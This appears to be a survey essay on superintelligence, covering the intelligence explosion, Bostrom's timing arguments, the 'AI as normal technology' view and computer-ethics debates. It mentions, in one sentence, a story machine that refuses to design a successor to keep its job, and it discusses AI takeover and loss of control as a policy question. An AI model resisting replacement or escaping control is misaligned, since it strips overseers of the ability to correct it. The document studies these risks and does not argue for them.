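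Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. The first is that the brain seems to be a machine, and people will probably be able to simulate it eventually. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without planning, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Critics have replied that a simulated brain would not really think or understand. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behavior, since a system that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

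The second premise depends on how people create the first AI. Computer programs and learning algorithms are usually easy to improve. Human reproduction also creates intelligence, but parents can't have more intelligent babies by getting better at sex. Brain simulation has a similar limit. Once a simulation is accurate, making it more accurate won't make it more intelligent, though researchers could run it faster or use it to study how brains work.

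Chalmers defends the third premise, the intelligence explosion, by mathematical induction. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some proportion. If every system can create another that is more intelligent by at least the same proportion, the sequence eventually reaches any level of intelligence. For example, if each system is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original creator.

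The reasoning is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The most important premise is what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that the first system is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator, the second is 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third is 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and so on. Each system improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21 percent more intelligent than the original creator. Such a machine would be impressive, but the gap between it and its creator would be far smaller than the gap between a human and a mouse.

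Chalmers thinks the thesis is plausible because small differences in ability can make a large difference to what people design. His example is Turing, who he says was not so far above the average person in ability, yet designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing relied on the work of other mathematicians, and many people with similar ability never invented anything comparable. Turing also didn't design a mind more intelligent than his own, which is what the thesis is about. Chalmers has a better reply, that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for long enough to reach superintelligence.

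Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a single measure of intelligence. Suppose that better programmers can create systems that are better still at programming. Programming ability could then explode, and any abilities correlated with it would increase too. The last-invention claim depends on this correlation. A system that wrote extraordinary software but was no better than a human at developing vaccines would not be the last invention anyone needs. Chalmers replies that such a system might be able to create another that was good at developing vaccines, which is reasonable but not guaranteed.

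Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

- *Structural obstacles* prevent the explosion itself. Human intelligence might be near the upper limit, people might be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or the returns might diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles* leave an explosion in one ability without much effect on the others.
- *Manifestation obstacles* stop people or machines from using abilities that they have.

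Only the manifestation obstacles count as defeaters, and there are two kinds. *Situational defeaters* are unfavorable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. *Motivational defeaters* are a lack of desire to build more intelligent systems, or a decision to prevent others from building them. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely. The machines might not want to create successors. Good had already discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead.

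Chalmers's conclusion is narrower than Good's. He concludes that there will be superintelligence unless something stops it, but not that superintelligence will do people's inventing for them. The second claim still requires Good's condition that the machine be docile, or something like it.

### Early, late or never

People who accept most of this argument have drawn opposite policy conclusions from it. Good's 1965 paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave little explanation, except that the machine might solve problems created by "microbes and men" and give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He suggested that it could be worth a "megakeynes", or a million times the £100 billion that another writer had estimated the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth to the world. But he added that the value could instead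 be negative by the same amount.

Good wanted the transition to intelligent machines to start early but not happen suddenly. In his IBM lecture he worried that no artificial brain would be useful until it was nearly large enough to design a better one, which would leave people very little time between having no good machines and having many. He therefore recommended simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

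Good seems to have changed his mind later. Barrat reports that Good wrote a short biography of himself, in the third person, when he received an award from the IEEE Computer Society in 1998. In it, Good wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. The evidence for the reversal is therefore Barrat's account of one unpublished document, though he quotes it at length and its meaning is clear.

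Good's reversal was about whether people would stay in control, and it doesn't affect his case for an intelligence explosion. In 1962 he had expected an American machine and a Russian machine to meet at a summit and decide to connect themselves into one, which might lead to world government. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would lead to disaster. Chalmers found the same rivalry when he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US military might try to prevent AI. They agreed that the military would not, because a foreign power might then build AI first.

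Bostrom argued in 2003 for building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could remove other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues for speed because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure both disease and aging. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

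His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today can expect to live about 40 more years on average. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. So if a launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means any risk below about 97 percent.

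That number depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. People of different ages would still disagree. An old woman with 10 years left could gain by accepting any risk below 67 percent, but the limit for a child with 70 years left would be 22 percent. The child also can't refuse the risk if somebody else launches a superintelligence, whereas a heart patient can refuse the operation.

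Bostrom then allows that waiting may make the launch safer. Suppose that a launch today would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and that a person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying from something else in the next year. If a year of safety research would reduce the risk to 14 percent, waiting raises her chance of surviving the launch from 80 to about 84 percent. If the research would reduce the risk only to 19 percent, waiting lowers her chance to about 79 percent. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years, though it can be longer when the initial risk is very high and research progresses slowly. He often favors developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

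All these results count only the interests of people already alive. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and notes that a 2003 paper of his reached a very different result. If future people count too, even a very long delay can be best in principle, provided it makes extinction less likely. Most people would probably not accept a 90 percent chance of human extinction to increase their own life expectancy, which suggests that they care about something his model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's newer paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That description is fair to Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly, but less fair to his advice to pause afterwards.

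Others want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group thinks people can't prevent it forever but can slow it down until the world is ready. A public statement in October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, want countries to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. According to Bostrom, even they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

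These policies rest on different assumptions about how likely superintelligence is to be safe, how quickly waiting would make it safer, and whether future generations count, but on similar assumptions about whether it would be powerful.

### Wang's warning

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published a version of Good's argument on 22 November 2026. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI will probably become the greatest contributor to progress in nearly every field. He thinks the remaining gaps are now in specialist know-how, experimentation and what he calls "plumbing", rather than in intelligence.

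His main evidence is a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) described the proof on 23 November as still under mathematical scrutiny. Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* reports that it has passed several computer checks and that independent mathematicians consider it almost certainly valid.

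Wang argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so AI should soon be able to automate it and improve itself. Good made the same inference from intelligence to machine design, and Wang uses the proof as evidence of the intelligence. Even if the proof is correct, the inference is doubtful, because mathematicians can check a proof without running experiments, whereas AI researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. Wang himself lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. Alpöge also worked with Claude on the proof, which makes it an example of the partnership between people and machines that Good expected to come before ultraintelligence.

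Wang is much less confident than Good was in 1965 that people will stay in control. He finds it hard to imagine them controlling unconstrained self-improvement, or a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He therefore opposes a "handover" of society to AI and wants technology that gives people more agency. In a later post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable". He also mentioned a proposal by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that AI companies should use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for self-improvement. In Chalmers's terms, such a choice would be a motivational defeater.

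A safeguard that relied on each company's restraint would be weak, because the companies are competing with each other, and Wang runs one of the labs trying to build superintelligence. Some politicians want a law instead. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to Wang's post by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

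## The view that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades and that people can stay in control of it. They focus more on what happens after someone builds a capable machine than on what such a machine could design, which is the question Good and Chalmers asked.

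### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They object to treating AI as a separate species with plans of its own. Their view is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool. They don't expect progress to stop there, but they decline to predict what comes later, since nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have predicted computers.

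The view is harder to test because it combines a prediction with a recommendation. If a government handed its decisions to an AI next year, critics could say the prediction had failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor could say the government had ignored their advice.

The name has also caused confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title but would not have conveyed their disagreement with people who think AI is exceptional. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, thinks the name is probably a misnomer because Narayanan doesn't seem to expect AI to stay narrow and tool-like forever, but just expects general AI to take longer.

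### Four stages and forty years

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which use software as the example.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Better language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
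| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Trials with professionals | Capable models can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Every team has software made just for it | Economic statistics | Organizations, laws and customs have to change |

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the main evidence for this is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, with belts and gears carrying its power to the machines. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine and left everything else alone, which gained them little. The large gains came after they realized that electricity could power a machine wherever it stood, so they could arrange the whole factory as a production line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and managed workers.

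Narayanan and Kapoor take this history from the economist Paul David, who found that the productivity benefits took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, counts from the invention of the dynamo in the 1870s and puts the delay at nearly half a century. The IMF (2025) describes a similar delay with steam, which required moving workers into factories, and with computers, which required firms to reorganize their administration. These are only a few cases, but in all of them the productivity benefits came long after the technology.

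Narayanan and Kapoor think the same thing is happening with AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because they had to practice on real roads.

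Adoption in ordinary office work was also slower than it looked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The study estimated that this raised labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, about a quarter of the percentage of hours spent using AI. At that ratio, using AI for 40 percent of working hours would raise productivity by 10 points. The figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence of early adoption than of its current pace.

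### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue against the common comparison between the race to build AGI and the Manhattan Project. A nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works, but AGI would be hard to recognize. Some commentators thought that OpenAI's model o3 already was AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. Even if everyone agreed that a system was AGI, it would not have an immediate effect as the bomb had on the war, because people would still have to build products with it and reorganize their work around them.

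One of OpenAI's definitions of AGI is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no laboratory test could show that a system meets this definition, because that depends on what people allow the system to do. Which work is valuable also changes, because when machines make a task cheap, people move to tasks that machines can't do yet. They conclude that businesses and governments shouldn't change their plans if a company announces it has built AGI.

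This goes too far, because a threshold can matter even if nobody can say exactly where it is. Parents can't name the day their child will first be able to open the medicine cabinet, but they should still fit a lock before then. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want early warning systems for recursive self-improvement, which they admit could have some sudden effects. They don't think definitions of AGI help detect it, though.

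### Resilience

*Nonproliferation* policies limit who can have powerful AI, for example by requiring licenses to build it or banning models that anyone can download. These policies make sense mainly if AI might suddenly become uncontrollable. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Suppose a criminal asks a language model for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so refusing it would also hinder honest users. An email filter, by contrast, works against fraud whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

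They also think nonproliferation would be easy to break. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and one leak could undo years of secrecy. If only a few companies could supply AI, a flaw in one model would affect everybody who relied on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the two approaches conflict. Making models freely available helps defenders and keeps a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it could also make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend starting with measures that help in either case, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. They would then cautiously promote open models and be ready to change the policy.

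The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their argument about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because its dangers can surprise even its developers, and that this could justify governments keeping some products off the market. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Slow adoption therefore doesn't protect against misuse, and their case depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

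Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly optimistic about AI's effect on cybersecurity. Automated tools have been finding software flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and although anyone could download them, defenders made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition because many schools, hospitals and power grids have poor defenses. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best private ones, so restrictions would give defenders little extra time. A few months could still be valuable if a hospital used them to repair its systems.

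Resilience is a good plan for harms that people can recover from. Bostrom worried that people might not be able to recover from the harms of superintelligence. Some resilience measures would help even then, because they prevent harm. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could check orders for dangerous sequences.

### Four goals that people confuse

Narayanan restated the view in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, which he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He said the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. This is a big exception, because Good predicted that kind of discontinuity. The 2025 essay had claimed that its argument would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

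Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but isn't losing sleep over it. He thinks people wrongly assume that it would bring AGI and then superintelligence almost automatically. He splits AGI into two goals, which makes four in all:

- *Recursive self-improvement* could mean only that a program tries many small changes to its successor and keeps those that work, as some software has done for years. It could also mean replacing the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI.
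- *Humanlike AI* would match people across a range of mental abilities. Narayanan thinks it is still a long way off, partly because AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative ones.
- *Economically transformative AI* could do a wide range of valuable work. He thinks today's models are already good enough for this, but that it will take a couple of decades to fit them into workplaces and change the rules.
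- *Superintelligence* would run into limits that no laboratory can remove, such as the years that clinical trials take. It couldn't predict the exact weather a year ahead either, because weather is chaotic.

Narayanan says none of the four implies any other. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing to Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands while far away but need several once they get close.

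The distinction is useful, and it is a good reason to ask what a company means when it claims to have achieved recursive self-improvement. But achieving one goal can make another much more likely without guaranteeing it, and that is reason enough to watch for the second. The distinction is also least convincing for the most ambitious kind of self-improvement, because an AI that replaced every AI researcher in the world would need much of the creativity that Narayanan includes under humanlike AI.

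### Laboratories don't wait for customers

Slow adoption by customers doesn't slow down an AI company that uses its own systems. A hospital may take years to approve an AI tool, but the company can give a new model to its own programmers on the day training finishes. If the model speeds up their research, they could build several better ones before the hospital decides on the first.

The comparison with electricity leaves out AI's possible effect on innovation. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until everybody had one. A few microscopes in the right laboratories, however, could lead to discoveries that helped people who never owned one. Baily and colleagues consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

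Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a better model in a laboratory doesn't help or harm anyone until somebody deploys it. This answer works fairly well for the economy but less well for safety, because a company that lets an AI write its code and run its experiments has already deployed it.

They can also point out that laboratories have their own bottlenecks. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, the engineer would finish only 1.5 times as fast. This limit would disappear if AI could also do the rest, such as deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result.

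### Software doesn't need a new factory

Companies can also adopt software much faster than they could rebuild a factory. An owner who wanted a production line had to pay for construction and new equipment, whereas a law firm can subscribe to an AI service in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having software is different from using it well. The lawyers still have to learn which tasks the AI gets wrong, and the firm has to decide who is liable for those mistakes. This is a good reason to expect delays, but they may not last 40 years.

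The factory owners' problem may not arise with a sufficiently capable AI. An AI with the abilities of a good manager could help reorganize a firm, whereas a motor couldn't plan a new factory. It could also take a job as a new employee does, since firms are already organized around employees. Narayanan says companies expect AI agents to be "drop-in replacements" for workers, as factory owners expected of electric power. His skepticism is reasonable for agents that are still unreliable, but much less so for an AI that learns a job as well as a person does.

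Economists also disagree about how fast AI will change the economy. According to the blog post *We Must Act Now*, more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a joint statement in 2026. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and over a "vastly shorter time frame". In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, one person who refused to sign agrees about the size of the change but considers the statement about its speed a very strong claim.

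### What the two camps agree on

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. In November 2025, three of its authors joined Kapoor, Narayanan and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini to publish *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. The group had first looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none.

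Their most important agreement is about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply, and can learn and adapt to new situations as well as they do. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal at all if somebody develops and deploys it within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed.

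The two sides disagree mainly about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* argues that laboratories could get there much sooner by automating their own research, and its writers' median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. A footnote repeats an earlier admission by Narayanan and Kapoor that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

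Both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. They also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently. The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis comes close to contradicting this, with more than two years left before 2029, but a mathematician worked on it with Claude.

The two sides agree on much of policy. Both hold that alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current systems control nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They want developers to be open about their safety measures and let independent auditors check them. They also think that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it. This suggests that even those who see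 AI as a normal technology are not certain it will stay one.

### The ethical problems that remain

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause serious harm even if it never escapes human control. Their list includes discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, inequality, mass surveillance and damage to democracy and the free press. They think that if AI is a normal technology, these risks are far more important than catastrophic ones. In one of his slides, Narayanan advises people to worry about "unchecked capitalism, not superintelligence".

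On this view, the ethical problems AI raises are mostly old ones. The Industrial Revolution also brought exploitation and inequality, and the harm came from people using machines for their own benefit. AI would bring new facts, but old moral principles would still apply to them. Those principles can still be hard to enforce. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records lost business, partly because a crash is easy to trace to the car. Social media companies have faced less pressure because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed anybody.

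The view that AI is a normal technology doesn't justify leaving AI unregulated. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and environmental damage.

In his keynote, Narayanan considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He thinks this would be catastrophic for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems were perfectly aligned. He wants laws and politics to prevent it, rather than relying on alignment to make it safe.

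Slow adoption would also leave the question of moral status open. If digital minds could suffer, mistreating them would be wrong whether they spread in one year or forty. A country that adopted them slowly would still have to decide whether each copy gets a vote, but it would have time to debate the question before copies outnumbered humans.

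## The view that the ethical problems are old, or do not depend on superior intelligence

Philosophers debated whether ordinary computers raise new ethical problems well before most of them took superintelligence seriously. The tests they proposed for whether a problem is new also apply to superintelligence, and by those tests its problems look less new than Bostrom suggested.

### The uniqueness dispute in computer ethics

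James Moor, in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985), argued that computers are special because people can mold them to do almost anything that consists of logical steps. This gives people new choices, often without any rules for making them, which Moor called a "policy vacuum". One of his examples was the protection of software. Before lawyers could apply existing law, they had to decide whether a program was a text, which copyright protects, a process, which a patent protects, or an idea, which nobody can own. Moor didn't think that every crime involving a computer raised such questions, and he treated the theft of office computers as ordinary burglary.

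Computers can also change which questions people ask. In 1984, American television networks used computers to announce the winner of the presidential election while people were still voting in more than half the states. Moor thought this raised the question of whether an election is fair if some voters already know the result, in addition to the older question of how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election.

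Maner (1996), in *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, goes further and considers a problem unique if a computer is essential to it, it depends on a property that only computers have, and it would not have arisen without them, at least in its present form. He tests this by looking for an analogy with another machine that makes it clear what to think about the computer. For example, a hospital's computer system in Washington broke down on 19 September 1989 because it counted the days since the start of 1900 and the number had become too large to store. A car's odometer also runs out of digits, but that doesn't make the brakes fail, so Maner rejects the analogy.

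Some of Maner's eight examples are weak. In one, a programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and makes $6,000 a year. Maner thinks this is a new kind of stealing, because nobody loses anything they care about. Moor had described a similar theft as ordinary stealing, which seems right. When criminals clipped slivers of silver from coins, each owner lost almost nothing, but English law punished clipping as treason. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, conclude that none of Maner's cases is uncontroversially unique. They would be very surprised if any significant moral problem belonged to only one field. But they also think computing is novel enough to require a new ethical theory, so someone can reject Maner's examples and still think ethics needs to change.

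Johnson (2001), in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, takes a middle position, describing computer-ethical problems as new species of traditional moral issues. Disputes about property are ancient, but software was unusual property because people could copy it without taking it away from its owner. Judges and legislators partly decided what software was by giving it copyright protection and later allowing patents on some of it. A new species of problem can therefore require a lot of new thinking without requiring a new moral theory.

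It is also unclear what uniqueness would prove. *Introduction to Cyberethics* (McKinlay, 2017) summarizes the philosopher Herman Tavani's warning that a technology can have unique features without raising unique ethical issues. Anonymous accounts make it easier to bully a teenager and harder to catch the bully, but the ethical issue is still bullying. Floridi and Sanders add that even a unique problem wouldn't need its own discipline.

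Himma (2007), in *Foundational issues in information ethics*, separates four claims that people might be making when they call computer ethics unique:

- Some acts involving computers have a moral quality that concepts such as "obligatory" and "permissible" can't describe. Himma sees little reason to believe this.
- Existing moral theories can't settle some of the problems, even if a perfectly intelligent person applies them.
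- People lack the analogies they would need to see how existing theories apply.
- Computers have a moral property that no other nonliving artifact has, such as moral standing.

The most important distinction here is between lacking a theory and lacking an analogy. An ethical theory can cover a case that resembles no earlier one, just as the rules of chess completely cover a position that baffles every player.

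### Three problems under the same tests

The table shows the results of applying the tests to three of the problems that Bostrom and his colleagues raise: a machine that nobody can correct, a million copied voters, and a mind with a stronger moral claim than any human.

| Problem | Is there a good analogy with another machine? | Does it fit an old moral category? | Do existing theories fail to settle it? | Does it require superior intelligence? |
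|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine nobody can correct | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A million copied voters | No | Mostly | Probably not | No |
| A mind with a stronger claim | No | Only partly | Perhaps | No |

All three problems are unique by Maner's test, but the test is too easy to pass because he only allows analogies with machines, and the best analogies for artificial minds are with people. A child king's regent may be cleverer than the king, command the army and refuse to give up power. People know they should limit a regent's powers before he takes office, because it may be too late afterwards. The same advice applies to a machine that nobody could correct. On most moral theories, it is also wrong to expose everyone to such a danger without a very good reason. The hard question is whether the machine would behave that way, which is a question of fact. So this is a new species of an old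 problem, though it does depend on superior intelligence.

The copied voters also have a precedent. In eighteenth-century Britain, where voting depended on property, landowners manufactured votes by dividing land among their supporters. Copying minds to win an election is similar, but the precedent is less helpful in deciding what to do with the voters afterwards. Removing a sham landowner from the register only took away a vote he should never have had, whereas taking the vote from a copied mind, if it is a person, denies it something that other persons have. The problem is therefore partly new, but it would arise even with minds of average ability.

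A mind with a stronger moral claim than any human comes closest to requiring new principles. It would have the moral standing that Himma mentions, which no earlier artifact had. It barely fits Johnson's categories, because Johnson thinks ethical issues are always about human beings. That view already seems too narrow, since it leaves out the wrong that cruelty does to animals themselves. Existing theories also conflict, because a utilitarian would sacrifice humans for the mind and someone who believes that all persons count equally would refuse. But Nozick's utility monster, a thought experiment that doesn't involve AI, raised the same conflict. AI would turn this unsolved puzzle into a practical decision, even if the mind weren't clever.

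### Corporations, states and markets

People already live under institutions that are more capable than any individual. A company can design and build an airliner, which no one could do alone. A tax office holds information about the population that no single citizen could gather, and a market sets millions of prices that no planner could work out. If the problem with superintelligence is being at the mercy of something more capable, that problem is centuries old, and people have developed remedies for it, such as constitutions, audits and competition law.

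Bostrom's definition excludes such organizations because they are not integrated intellects and do worse than single humans in many fields. A 1999 chess game supports him. Garry Kasparov played against more than 50,000 people, who voted online on each move, and he won after four months. The crowd played much better than most of its members could have played alone, but combining their votes did not produce a mind better than his.

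So Bostrom is right that a corporation is not a superintelligence, but the argument from precedent only requires that corporations raise the same ethical problems. The East India Company had no single mind and still conquered much of India, which suggests that the problem is old. The precedent gives little reason to think that people are good at solving it, since the British Parliament began to regulate the company seriously in 1773 but did not take away its power to govern until 1858, after a huge rebellion.

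A better reply than Bostrom's is that corporations are made of people. A company needs employees to carry out anything monstrous, and they can refuse, strike or talk to a newspaper. The rebellion against the East India Company began among its own soldiers. Corporations also need customers, so they have some reason to keep people alive. A superintelligence that could do all the work itself would not need anyone's cooperation.

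A powerful agent that doesn't depend on people would therefore be new. Such independence comes partly from automation, since even a mediocre program could run a warehouse without staff, but people could still shut the warehouse down. Independence becomes dangerous on a large scale only when the agents are also capable or numerous enough to resist being shut down.

Markets, unlike companies and states, can do harm that nobody decided on. On 11 September 1986, the Dow Jones stock index fell by 86.61 points. Maner reports that many analysts thought computerized trading had accelerated the fall but not started it. The programs looked for small price differences using arithmetic that anyone could do on paper, but too slowly to make money from it. Each trader could truthfully say that his own program had only made some sensible trades.

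### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a related problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair only if they could predict and control its behavior. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. It would then be unfair to blame them, and it would make no sense to blame the machine. Society can stop using such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

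Suppose a delivery robot learns from experience which routes are fastest. It discovers a shortcut through a playground and knocks over a child. Nobody programmed the shortcut. The manufacturer tested the robot carefully and never saw it do this, and the shop that owns it followed the manual, so everyone involved has a reasonable excuse.

Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the patterns a learning system uses change when it gets new data or feedback, and that even its programmer does not really know these patterns. Careful tests can therefore miss behavior that a robot learns later.

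Programs were hard to predict even before they could learn. Maner calculated that testing every possible input to a simple form, with a name, an address and a telephone number, would take about 10<sup>66</sup> tests, which at a trillion tests a second would last far longer than the age of the universe. But after an ordinary program fails, investigators can often find the faulty line and ask whether a careful programmer would have noticed it, while a system that learned its behavior may have no such line.

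Matthias's argument has a weakness, because knowing that a machine is unpredictable is itself a reason for caution. Someone who keeps a tiger can't predict when it will bite, but she chooses to take that risk, just as a company does when it sends a learning robot into a street full of children. The law often makes people pay for the harm such risks cause, even if they were careful, and it makes employers pay for accidents their employees cause. Müller thinks ethicists tend to underestimate how far current regulation reaches, and he gives product liability as an example.

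Liability solves only part of the problem. Liability rules can get the child's treatment paid for, but they don't show that anybody behaved badly. That is fine when an accident is nobody's fault. Having nobody to hold responsible is much worse when a learning system decides which prisoners get bail, because a prisoner who stays in jail for a bad reason deserves both money and an explanation from someone who can give one.

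The responsibility gap is a fairly new problem that does not depend on superior intelligence. It could arise with a robot less intelligent than a dog. Greater intelligence might even close the gap, because a machine that understood moral reasons as well as an adult does could be responsible for its own actions. The gap is widest for machines capable enough to surprise their makers but too simple to deserve blame. In Johnson's terms, the gap is a new species of a familiar moral problem, since one of her examples of a familiar moral idea is taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions.

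### Whom talk of AGI serves

One political objection to the claim that AI beyond human intelligence raises new ethical problems is that discussing the claim does harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, argued this at length in a 2025 report. The report calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a machine that could solve every problem seems to justify any sacrifice made to build it.

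The report's clearest example is climate change. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, dismissed concerns about data centers' effect on the climate, arguing that people won't coordinate to solve the problem anyway, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. AI Now objects that this hides the political work needed, such as international cooperation and finding homes for refugees. People who sold earlier technical fixes had to show how the fixes would work, but nobody has to explain how AGI would stop climate change, because AGI is supposed to figure that out.

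AI Now also thinks the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to a few large companies and gives governments an excuse to neglect the effects of existing AI. Another of its worries is who counts as an expert. If AGI is about to transform medicine, its builders seem more important than nurses, although nurses know much more about what goes wrong on a ward.

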